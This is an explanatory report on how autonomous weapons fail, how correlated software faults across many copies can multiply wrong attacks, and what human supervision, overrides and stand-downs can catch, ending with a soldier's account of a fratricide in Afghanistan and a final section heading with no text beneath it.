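# How autonomous weapons fail and what human oversight can correct

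## What autonomous weapons are and how people supervise them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person switches it on and decides where and for how long it may operate, and sensors and software then determine what it hits. Such weapons have existed for longer than the name suggests, and they don't need artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists existing examples that include landmines, the automatic guns that protect warships, and certain loitering munitions, which are one-way aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it.

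Every autonomous weapon uses a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack, based on features such as a military vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, or speed and direction. The weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to the profile. Its user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

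Armed forces let weapons identify and attack targets on their own mainly because some attacks arrive too fast for a person to respond, and because radio jamming in some places keeps a person from staying in contact with the weapon. If the weapon misidentifies a target, it attacks something nobody chose, and the damage depends on who can notice the mistake and how quickly they can stop the weapon.

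The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of those, 49 could select and attack targets by themselves, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The survey predates most of the drone development during the war in Ukraine, so today's numbers are surely higher.

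### The steps of an attack

Suppose an air-defence battery is guarding an airbase. The first step is detection, in which its radar picks up echoes and software joins successive ones into a track, meaning one object with a position, speed and heading. The second is classification, in which the computer compares the track with its profiles (a ballistic missile falls fast and steeply, an airliner cruises level). The computer may also send a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The third step is the decision to attack the track. The battery then launches an interceptor at a moment the computer has calculated, and the interceptor steers by its own seeker in the last seconds before impact.

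Software can perform all five steps. Under the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous when software performs four of them, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target.

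The distinction therefore depends entirely on the third step, the decision, which is less independent of detection and classification than it looks. The person deciding usually sees the results of those two steps and may see little else. If the software has labelled an airliner as a missile, the operator is deciding how to respond to what appears to be a missile.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

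*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three degrees of human supervision by what the machine does when nobody intervenes.

A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person to approve each attack before carrying it out, which is called having a human in the loop. The American HARM missile is an example. An aircrew fires it at a radar they know about or have good reason to expect, and it homes in on the radar's emissions. The missile does the last part of the search by itself, but its field of view is narrow and it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so if the crew has used it properly, it will hit the radar they intended.

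A supervised weapon can attack by itself while a person, described as being "on the loop", watches and can stop it. Close-in weapon systems, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, work this way. These guns are a ship's last defense against missiles that are a few seconds away. The crew could not approve each burst in time, so they put the gun in automatic mode and keep the ability to cancel or suspend its fire.

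When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, searches a wide area for enemy radars and crashes into the one it finds. Its operators need to know only roughly where radars are likely to be. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and the operators may have no way to recall it.

HARM and Harpy both hunt radars and could in principle carry the same seeker running the same software. Scharre asks what happens if that software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one. A HARM could hit the friendly radar only if it lay inside the seeker's narrow view during a few minutes of flight, and a crew that learned of the bad hit could decide not to fire the next missile. A Harpy with the same fault has more than thirty times as long to find a wrong target, over a far larger area. Its crew could also hold back further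 launches, but the Harpies already in the air would keep searching.

The US directive treats supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, and this report uses the term in the same broad sense. A weapon's category depends as much on how people use it as on how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. The drone can run a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. Conversely, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says a human operator carries out its strikes, but a United Nations report on its use in Libya led some analysts to conclude that it had attacked without a data link to anyone. The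 manufacturer disputes this. A supervised weapon can also become unsupervised in mid-flight if jamming cuts its radio link.

Supervision is easy to establish on paper, but the ICRC lists three things a person on the loop needs in practice: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control. If any one is missing, the other two are useless. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car. A steering wheel and brake help an attentive person in a slow car, but at motorway speed in dense traffic, they give a passenger who has been looking elsewhere only "the illusion of control".

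### Programs that only recommend

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. It does not fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's definition excludes it. The distinction is sound because when an officer picks a specific target from a list, an identifiable person knows what the attack is aimed at and can judge whether it is lawful. The user of a Harpy never knows which specific target it will attack.

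In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) think the line exempts too many systems, because a system that advises commanders can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. They would apply extra scrutiny wherever machine learning contributes to or advises on the use of force, whether or not a human signs off. Their list of such systems includes both armed drones and Project Maven, a US military program.

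The ICRC's line makes sense for assigning legal responsibility, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues have the better argument about catching errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Scharre concedes in a footnote that the safety of a human in the loop assumes the operator has enough information for a real decision and is not giving "merely pro forma approval". An analyst who approves every name or building a program puts forward is in the loop by any formal definition, but adds nothing except delay. Experiments can measure how often people behave this way.

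### Where failures come from

A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. The US directive lists around a dozen causes of failure, from coding errors to decoys, which fit fairly well into six groups by origin. Several of the clearest examples don't involve weapons.

- Design or software fault: the system does what its makers built, and they built it wrong. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers on crossing the international date line during their first Pacific deployment, as Scharre recounts, because testing had not caught how the software would handle the line.
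- A situation unlike the training or test data: the system meets something its makers never showed it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a targeting model that learned on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.
- Bad input data: the software works, but a sensor feeds it something false. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009 the airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots misread the aircraft's behaviour until it stalled into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.
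- Enemy deception: an opponent feeds the system false signals or breaks into it. A decoy transmitter could draw a radar-hunting munition onto the wrong spot.
- Unexpected interaction between systems: each part behaves more or less as its makers expected, and the combination does not. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps.
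- Human misuse: people use the weapon where or how they should not. Armies have laid mines with far fewer restrictions than they place on other autonomous weapons, with what the ICRC calls "unacceptable humanitarian consequences".

Testing reduces the first kind but doesn't eliminate it. Scharre quotes an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so it would still have at least 2,000 errors at the lower rate and at least 10,000 at the higher. Most will be harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

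The second kind is worse, because a good test record can hide it. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon may be very reliable in every condition its makers tested and still be unpredictable in one they did not. Image-recognition software can be unpredictable in strange ways. In an experiment that Scharre describes, neural networks that could identify ordinary objects about as well as people do also labelled patterns resembling television static as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A human supervisor has no intuition for such mistakes and will not be watching for them.

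Real accidents tend to mix the categories. At Three Mile Island the emergency cooling should have made up for the lost pumps, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed as well. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve eight minutes into the accident and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. They were present, trained and trying to intervene the whole time, but they did not correctly understand what the plant was doing.

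### Four chances to catch a mistake

Human oversight of a weapon can take four forms, and they come into play at different moments.

Institutional review is examination by people outside the crew. It consists of testing and legal review before the weapon is fielded, and an inquiry after an accident. It is slow, but it is the only one of the four forms of supervision that can change the design.

In a peer check, a second person or system tests the first one's judgement before or during an attack. For example, another officer might question the classification, or a neighbouring ship's radar might show the object climbing when the first judgement implies it should be diving. The US Navy calls the human form "forceful backup". Peer checks belong mainly between classification and launch, and they are most useful when the second opinion rests on different evidence from the first.

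An override is a human action that stops or changes an attack the machine has begun or is about to begin. An operator can override the weapon from the time it selects a target until impact, which may be a few seconds for a close-in gun. Operators cannot override a Harpy when they have no contact with it.

When something has gone wrong, someone with authority can order a stand-down, which suspends a unit, a type of equipment or an activity while people examine the problem. A stand-down protects all later targets, whereas an override saves only one. It therefore largely determines the time to stop, which is the time from the first wrong attack until no weapon with the same fault can attack. Even if a force halts all Harpy launches as soon as it learns of an error, the last Harpy launched may keep searching for targets for another two and a half hours.

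The less closely people supervise a weapon, the more they have to decide before activating it. A person in the loop can judge each target as it comes up, but if nobody is watching, all the judgement has to happen before activation. The ICRC concludes that the law therefore requires commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the entire area and period in which it is active. It thinks they can do so only under strict limits on targets, place and time. This assessment is hard even for a weapon that attacks radars, and much harder for one that attacks people, because their status can change between launch and strike.

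### Autonomous attack in late 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service are still defensive, attack objects rather than people, and have an operator watching. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that none in use attacked people without human authorization, but that has changed. In 2024 a Ukrainian company sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut to attack whatever they found there. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a report that two Russian soldiers died, adding "if true". The company's owner says nobody had any link to the drones after launch, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. In July 2026 Ukraine documented its first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kryzhanivska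 (2026) notes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator.

These remain exceptions. The company has not repeated its test, and a Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. Pilots at the front far more often use machine vision for a narrower task. The pilot picks a target on a screen, the software locks on, and the drone holds its course through the last seconds even if jamming cuts the signal. According to Just Security, when Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups by hand and the drones could carry on after losing contact. The software on board could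 also identify and prioritize targets within those groups, so the operators decided less than the phrase "human in the loop" implies.

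## Why one fault can produce many wrong attacks

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might go wrong less often than one with a person in control, but he worries about how much damage it can do before someone stops it, and about how many identical weapons may be going wrong at the same time.

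The argument has four premises. Copies of a weapon share their faults. The weapon cannot detect that it is attacking the wrong target. It attacks faster than people can intervene. And complex systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so designers cannot remove every fault beforehand. If all four hold, a military that fields large numbers of autonomous weapons for long enough will eventually see one fault cause many wrong attacks. Scharre calls the worst version "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of a force's own weapons attack it. The argument needs all four premises. For example, a fault that is in only one weapon, or that the crew can stop after the first shot, causes an accident of ordinary size.

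Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential grows with the size of the warhead, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's reach and the time before someone intervenes. It does not depend on the probability of failure. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if the quadcopter has worse software.

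The two radar-hunting weapons, HARM and Harpy, carry one warhead each, so neither can destroy more than one wrong target. Scharre imagines putting the same seeker on a reusable drone that carries several missiles and can stay up for 8 to 24 hours. If the seeker confuses friendly radars with enemy ones but the drone radios each target to a controller for approval, the drone might destroy one friendly radar, and the controller can then refuse the next request. Without the radio link, the drone keeps attacking friendly radars until it runs out of missiles.

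### The runaway gun

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares a failing autonomous weapon to a broken machine gun. When a gunner releases the trigger, a small metal part called the sear normally catches the gun's moving parts and stops them. If the sear is too worn to catch them, the gun keeps firing. Soldiers call this a runaway gun. They can stop it only by breaking the ammunition belt, and until then they have to keep it pointed somewhere harmless. Scharre's outpost in Afghanistan had a runaway gun after a gunner tried to take a loaded weapon apart. Nobody died there, but in 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun ran away on a firing range, swung towards friendly lines and killed nine soldiers.

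An autonomous weapon can repeat an error because it has no way to detect it. "The machine doesn't know it's making a mistake," the US Army researcher John Hawley told Scharre. Suppose a weapon misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. Its sensors matched the bus to a target and its missile hit the bus, so no signal inside the weapon distinguishes this attack from a correct one, and it will treat the next bus the same way.

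Comparing an autonomous weapon to a runaway gun understates the danger in one way, because the autonomous weapon aims, while the gun sprays bullets wherever it happens to point. But the comparison also overstates the danger, because the gunner is lying next to the gun and can reach the ammunition belt to stop it, and a warship's crew can likewise cut the power to their own guns. The comparison is therefore good for weapons that nobody can reach but poor for most of the defensive systems in service.

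A weapon can also repeat an error without having a broken part for an inspector to find. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021) points out that software can work exactly as designed and still spread a bad answer through a whole population. One neural network for Pittsburgh hospitals treated asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia, and an Amazon tool for ranking job candidates systematically marked women down.

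People sometimes catch these errors because they know things that are not in the target profile. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. As Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours, Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at about even and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon by camera towards a supposed Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple, and the crew steered the weapon into an empty field with three seconds left.

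These examples show that a person can catch this kind of error, but not how often people do. An equally long list of people getting it wrong would be easy to compile.

### A thousand copies

Armed forces buy weapons in bulk, and a flaw in one weapon is likely to be in all the others of its type. John Borrie of the UN's disarmament research institute told Scharre that this could lead to "incidents of mass lethality". Scharre says human mistakes vary from person to person. Two people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

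If N weapons each make one attack, and each has a probability p of attacking the wrong thing, the expected number of wrong attacks is Np whether or not the weapons share their faults. Sharing faults changes the spread around that average, which depends on the correlation r between one weapon's errors and another's. When r is 0, one weapon's error is no evidence about whether the others will err, and when r is 1, they all err together or not at all.

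Each weapon contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, or Np(1 − p) for the fleet. Counting each pair of weapons once in each direction gives N(N − 1) pairings, and each adds another rp(1 − p). The total variance is therefore Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet size, a correlation too small to notice between two weapons can account for most of the variance in a fleet of a thousand.

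As an illustration, take 1,000 weapons with an error rate of 1 per cent:

| Correlation r | Expected wrong attacks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

A correlation of 0.1 could arise if, on average, one mission in eleven exposes the fleet to a condition its software can't handle, causing 110 of the 1,000 weapons to attack the wrong thing, and the other missions produce no errors. The average is still 10 wrong attacks per mission, but if the errors were independent, a mission with even 20 would be rare. Clustered errors would also be easier to miss in trials. Ten missions would have nearly a 40 per cent chance of showing no errors at all, whereas ten missions with independent errors would show about a hundred.

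Scharre gives no figure for r, which must vary a great deal with the fault because identical software makes identical mistakes only when it gets similar inputs. The eight F-22s whose computers failed at the international date line crossed it together, so r was close to 1 for that fault. But two identical drones over different villages receive different images, and a fault that needs a low sun and a tin roof may affect only one of them.

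Buying different software for different weapons should make their failures less correlated, but maybe not by much. Jeff Clune studies "fooling images", such as the static that neural networks labelled as animals. He told Scharre that the networks' vulnerability to these images came from their basic structure. At the time, essentially every deep neural network in common use had this weakness, whatever its design.

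### How long stopping takes

After a fault appears, the number of wrong attacks it causes before correction is the rate of attack, times the share of attacks that are wrong, times the time taken to stop them. Suppose 200 weapons each make one attack an hour, and a fault makes 20 per cent of those attacks wrong, or 40 an hour. The fleet will have made 10 wrong attacks if someone halts it after 15 minutes, and 960 if that takes a day.

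These numbers are invented, but they show how much it matters how quickly the fleet is stopped. To cut wrong attacks from 960 to 10 through better targeting alone, engineers would have to reduce the share of wrong attacks from 20 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Few software projects achieve an improvement that large, whereas a commander with a working radio and some reason for suspicion might stop the fleet in 15 minutes.

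Suspecting a fault in the weapon type may be the hard part, because someone has to learn that an attack hit the wrong thing and then realize that the type is at fault, rather than bad luck or one bad unit. The report then has to reach a person with the authority to ground every weapon of that type, and the order has to reach the weapons. Ammunition also limits the number of wrong attacks. If the 200 weapons are one-way drones, they can make only 200 attacks, 40 of them wrong. Any further damage depends on how quickly people launch replacements, and they can stop launching them.

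The order will not reach a weapon that has lost its radio link, so what the weapon does next depends largely on how its designers programmed it to respond. Scharre distinguishes three designs. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people approved beforehand. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" weapon continues to find and attack new targets.

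Something similar has already happened on stock exchanges. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. US regulators traced the start to an automated order that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and said high-speed trading programs had then reacted to the fall. Other researchers dispute that account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading in a stock when its price drops too fast. On one day in August 2015 they halted trading more than 1,000 times.

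An exchange can halt all trading at once. Nobody can do that in a war, but a military can put circuit breakers on its own side. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software finds the incoming round, tracks friendly aircraft and marks off the airspace around them, but a person must press a button to approve each engagement. That person can stop each wrong engagement if the software fails, provided they have a few seconds to spare and are really checking.

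### Normal accidents

Scharre takes his last premise from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who tried to explain in *Normal Accidents* why well-run organizations have disasters. Perrow blames a combination of two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one office rarely spreads to the rest. A nuclear plant or a modern air-defence system is both complex and tightly coupled, so with enough use an accident is bound to happen, which is why Perrow calls such accidents normal.

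When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt the jolt, but they and the engineers on the ground still needed 17 minutes to work out why the instrument readings were so strange. When a fleet of weapons malfunctions, the time operators spend working out what is wrong is part of the time it takes to stop the fleet.

Having many backups helps less than it may seem to, because one event can disable several at once. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had defences against earthquakes, power loss and flooding, including 13 backup generators behind a 30-foot wall. In 2011 one earthquake cut the outside power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which went over the wall and disabled 12 of the generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

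A fault that misleads a weapon can also mislead the people checking it. Suppose a checker reviews a weapon's proposed targets and misses only 10 per cent of the errors that are unrelated to the checker's own information. Suppose also that half of the weapon's errors come from data the checker relies on too, such as a wrong map or a false radar track. The checker misses all of those, so the total missed is 10 per cent of one half plus 100 per cent of the other, or 55 per cent. A second equally good checker, working independently but from the same data, reduces this only to 50.5 per cent, and a third makes almost no further difference. Adding one mediocre checker with a separate source of information would do more good than adding any number of excellent checkers who use the same data.

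"Inevitable over a long enough period" doesn't specify a rate. It is equally true of an accident that happens every ten years and one that happens every ten thousand, and a defence ministry would want to know the difference before buying a weapon. Scharre accepts that nobody can estimate such rates well. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers gave the lower ones. The loss of *Columbia*, fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*, suggests that the engineers were closer.

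Organizations can also greatly reduce the accident rate. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, it began a strict safety programme covering design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that every service in every country could keep up such standards for autonomous weapons. He is probably right, but accidents described as "inevitable" can still be made rare.

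### What testing can rule out

Testing a weapon before fielding it can establish its failure rate only roughly. If the weapon fails with probability p in each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For 300 tests, that chance drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. So 300 tests without a failure allow testers to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero or even as low as one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

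Even a very low failure rate may allow many wrong attacks if a weapon encounters enough friendly aircraft. Scharre supposes that testers have verified a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft. An official US panel estimated that Patriot air-defence units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so that rate could mean hundreds of fratricides in one campaign. A run of 300 tests without a failure can support only a limit of 1 per cent, which would allow 10,000 fratricides for every million encounters.

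All of this holds only for the conditions tested. Three hundred runs without a failure in a dry desert put no limit on the failure rate in fog. Flying 300 copies through one scenario on one afternoon also doesn't amount to 300 independent tests. If the copies' errors are strongly correlated, the flights provide closer to one test's worth of evidence.

### An enemy who looks for the fault

The failures described so far happen by chance. Everyone involved in a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a weapon has an enemy who wants it to fail. Scharre warns that, besides breaking into the weapon's systems or sending it false signals, an enemy could use "behavioural hacking", learning how the weapon reacts and then creating situations where it reacts badly.

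Failure rates measured in testing don't hold against an enemy who can trigger a fault on purpose. A fault that shows up by chance in one encounter out of 10,000 will show up in every encounter where an enemy arranges to trigger it. Since the copies share the fault, the enemy has to find it only once. This is why Scharre warns, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that good test results don't show what an opponent will do.

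False data has already fooled automated traders on a large scale. In 2013 someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and stocks plunged until the agency corrected the report. An enemy who gained control of a weapon could do more harm than a runaway gun, because the enemy would choose its targets.

Two obvious defences have problems. The first is to correct the fault as soon as somebody finds it. Clune and others tried this with fooling images, by training networks to reject the ones they had found. The networks learned to reject those images, but the researchers could always make more. Clune called it whack-a-mole with "an infinite number of holes". The second is to cut the weapon's radio link so that nobody can hack it remotely. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the owners can no longer call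 the weapon back. Scharre thinks this would usually be a bad trade, because it makes a hack somewhat less likely but much more harmful.

Enemies deceive soldiers too, and fighters have dressed as civilians for centuries. But a trick that fools one soldier may fail on the next, who might think something looks odd.

### How good are soldiers?

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics who argue this way overrate human beings. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that they compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger, and that no such soldier exists. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons follow the laws of war better than people do.

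There is plenty of evidence that soldiers make mistakes. CNA (2018), a research organization that analyses US military operations, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, 17 per cent of US casualties came from fratricide. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, add figures for the 1991 Gulf War, when friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 US armoured vehicles lost. (They also cite CNA's Afghan figure as covering all civilian casualties in the war. It covers only those that US forces caused.)

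One of the Afghan cases shows how several errors can combine. Girls and young women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where insurgents had attacked US troops. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. American soldiers mistook them for men because their heads were bare, mistook the sickles for guns, and inferred from the earlier attacks that another was coming. The soldiers killed one and wounded four.

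Soldiers also share some mistakes, so Scharre's contrast is too strong. Trabucco and Heller describe a "friend/foe bias", in which soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. In experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too, and nearly every infantryman holds one. Heat, noise and lack of sleep also affect a whole unit at the same time. Soldiers' errors must therefore be correlated to some degree, and machines' errors must usually be less than perfectly correlated.

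I would still expect the machines' figure to be higher.

 

A shared bias makes many soldiers more likely to make the same mistake, but some will hesitate, and one may tell the others to hold their fire. Copies of the same software produce the same answer every time they receive the same input.

### Fixing every copy at once

The copying that spreads a fault also lets engineers install a correction in every weapon of that type, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one and repeat the training with each new intake. Trabucco and Heller stress that the known ways of reducing human bias rely on slow, deliberate reasoning, which people under fire have no time for. They expect machines to keep improving while soldiers stay roughly as they are.

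This is a good argument about the long run, but a correction doesn't help much on the day of the failure, because it comes only after someone has noticed the fault, found its cause and tested the new version. An update can also carry a new fault to every weapon at once. And learning can be slow. The cruiser *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for warships, when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A Navy captain with long experience of Aegis told Scharre that understanding its complexity had been "a thirty-year process", and that the process would have to start again with a fully autonomous weapon.

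### A better average against a worse day

In *Army of None*, Scharre calls the objection that machines may make fewer mistakes than people a "red herring". He says that if a machine does a task better, the machine should do it, with a person there to stop it when it fails. The important questions are how much damage it could do when it fails and whether people can accept that damage.

This conclusion is hasty. If soldiers doing the same job as the 1,000 weapons in the earlier example made about 20 wrong attacks on every mission, they would make about 220 over eleven missions. The weapons would make 110, all on the eleventh mission. Anyone who counts every victim equally should therefore choose the weapons, despite the eleventh mission.

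Someone who prefers the soldiers has to think that 110 wrong attacks in one day are worse than 220 spread over eleven missions. That is sometimes true, because a hundred attacks on a neutral country's ships in an hour could start a war, and an air force that loses a hundred of its own aircraft in a day may lose the war it is fighting. But it is hard to see why it should matter to the families of people killed by mistake in a long counter-insurgency whether the deaths came on the same day. So the argument from the worst day is strongest for air defence, naval weapons and crises between major powers, and weaker for the kind of killing that most worries humanitarian organizations.

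Scharre prefers a good machine supervised by a person, which would avoid the dilemma where there is a working link and enough time. Where either is missing, the choice may be between an unsupervised weapon and a frightened soldier. He notes a similar limit in chess, where a human partner could improve a computer's play in slow games but added nothing, or even introduced errors, with only 30 to 60 seconds to think.

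### What each side would have to show

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, rejects the comparison between humans and machines altogether. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo 2025), a reply to Heller, makes two main objections. First, the data needed for a comparison don't exist. There are no proper statistics on how often soldiers choose the wrong target, and a machine's accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to new circumstances. States also haven't agreed on how much error is acceptable. Second, human and machine errors are hard to separate, because people label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software then shapes what its users believe. A wrong attack may come from several such errors, each making the others worse.

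Bo is right that the statistics needed to compare human and machine error rates are missing. The casualty studies report what share of casualties came from misidentification, but not how many times soldiers looked at a person or a vehicle and judged correctly, so they give no human error rate to compare with the machine's. Bo also says that the potential for error is even greater with AI systems that recommend targets to people than with autonomous weapons, but nobody can make that comparison without the missing statistics either.

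Her point about mixed errors is strongest where people and software work on each target together. It is weaker for a Harpy already in the air. People chose its target profile and search area, but they no longer influence which target it selects, so it makes sense to ask how often that selection is wrong.

Trabucco and Heller propose listing the mental tasks that a rule of war requires, such as telling a civilian truck full of building supplies from a military one. They would measure how well machines and soldiers do each task now, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which one does better than the other. This would be worth doing, but it would yield averages, and Scharre's argument could hold whatever those averages were. To answer him, the researchers would also have to run many copies of a weapon in the same difficult conditions, with someone trying to deceive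 the weapons, and report the worst results along with the mean.

Scharre would have to show that errors in real fleets cluster much more than soldiers' errors do, and that people take too long to stop them. He would also have to explain, for each use, why a rare disaster outweighs any lives saved between disasters. For Bo, the whole team should be measured by comparing how often officers attack the wrong target with and without the software, on the same cases.

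In 2018, CNA asked states to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It added that if autonomous weapons had the lower rate, using them might count as one of the "feasible precautions" that the law of war requires attackers to take. Trabucco and Heller go further and think a state that owned such weapons would then be legally obliged to use them.

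## How armed forces catch and correct human error

Nobody knows how often soldiers attack the wrong target. But detailed accounts of particular mistakes show how people discovered each one, what stopped it and how much the organization learned.

### Khowst, August 2009

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Three platoons landed on a high ridge in the dark to hunt fighters in a network of camps. Twenty hours later, they had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and they were still fighting. Smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

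Ramos had intercepted radio messages indicating that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers looking through high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong position, hurting two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. After a panicked call came over the radio, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

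Three sources that agree are much better evidence than one only if each could have come out differently. The intercepts may well have been accurate, since enemy fighters were on the mountain, but Ramos could not tell from them whether the figures in the scopes were those fighters. The snipers and machine-gunners were all looking through the smoke after twenty hours of combat, and all had reason to expect the enemy. Ramos doesn't say whether the gunners had heard the snipers' report before they gave their own, though the word "confirmed" suggests they had.

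Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the intercepts put the odds at 3 to 1 that the figures are enemy fighters, and an observer is three times as likely to report "enemy" when looking at an enemy as when looking at a Ranger. The snipers' report raises the odds to 9 to 1, and an independent report from the gunners raises them to 27 to 1, so the chance of firing on Rangers is 1 in 28. If the gunners are only repeating the snipers, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the chance is 1 in 10. If the snipers have also heard that the enemy is coming and would call any moving figure the enemy, their report adds nothing either, and the chance is 1 in 4, although the leader hears the same three reports in every case.

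A different kind of evidence, above all the positions of the other Rangers, would have helped more than a fourth observer. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would have served as a peer check on a human judgement.

The mistake came to light quickly because people under fire, or close to them, had a radio and the shooters believed them. The Afghan girls who were cutting grass when American soldiers shot them had no way to make such a call. How quickly the mistake in Khowst was corrected therefore depended less on anyone's judgement than on a working link between the shooters and the people they were hitting. The same kind of call could help correct a weapon's error if its operator can still reach the weapon.

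### Ramos's case for human judgement

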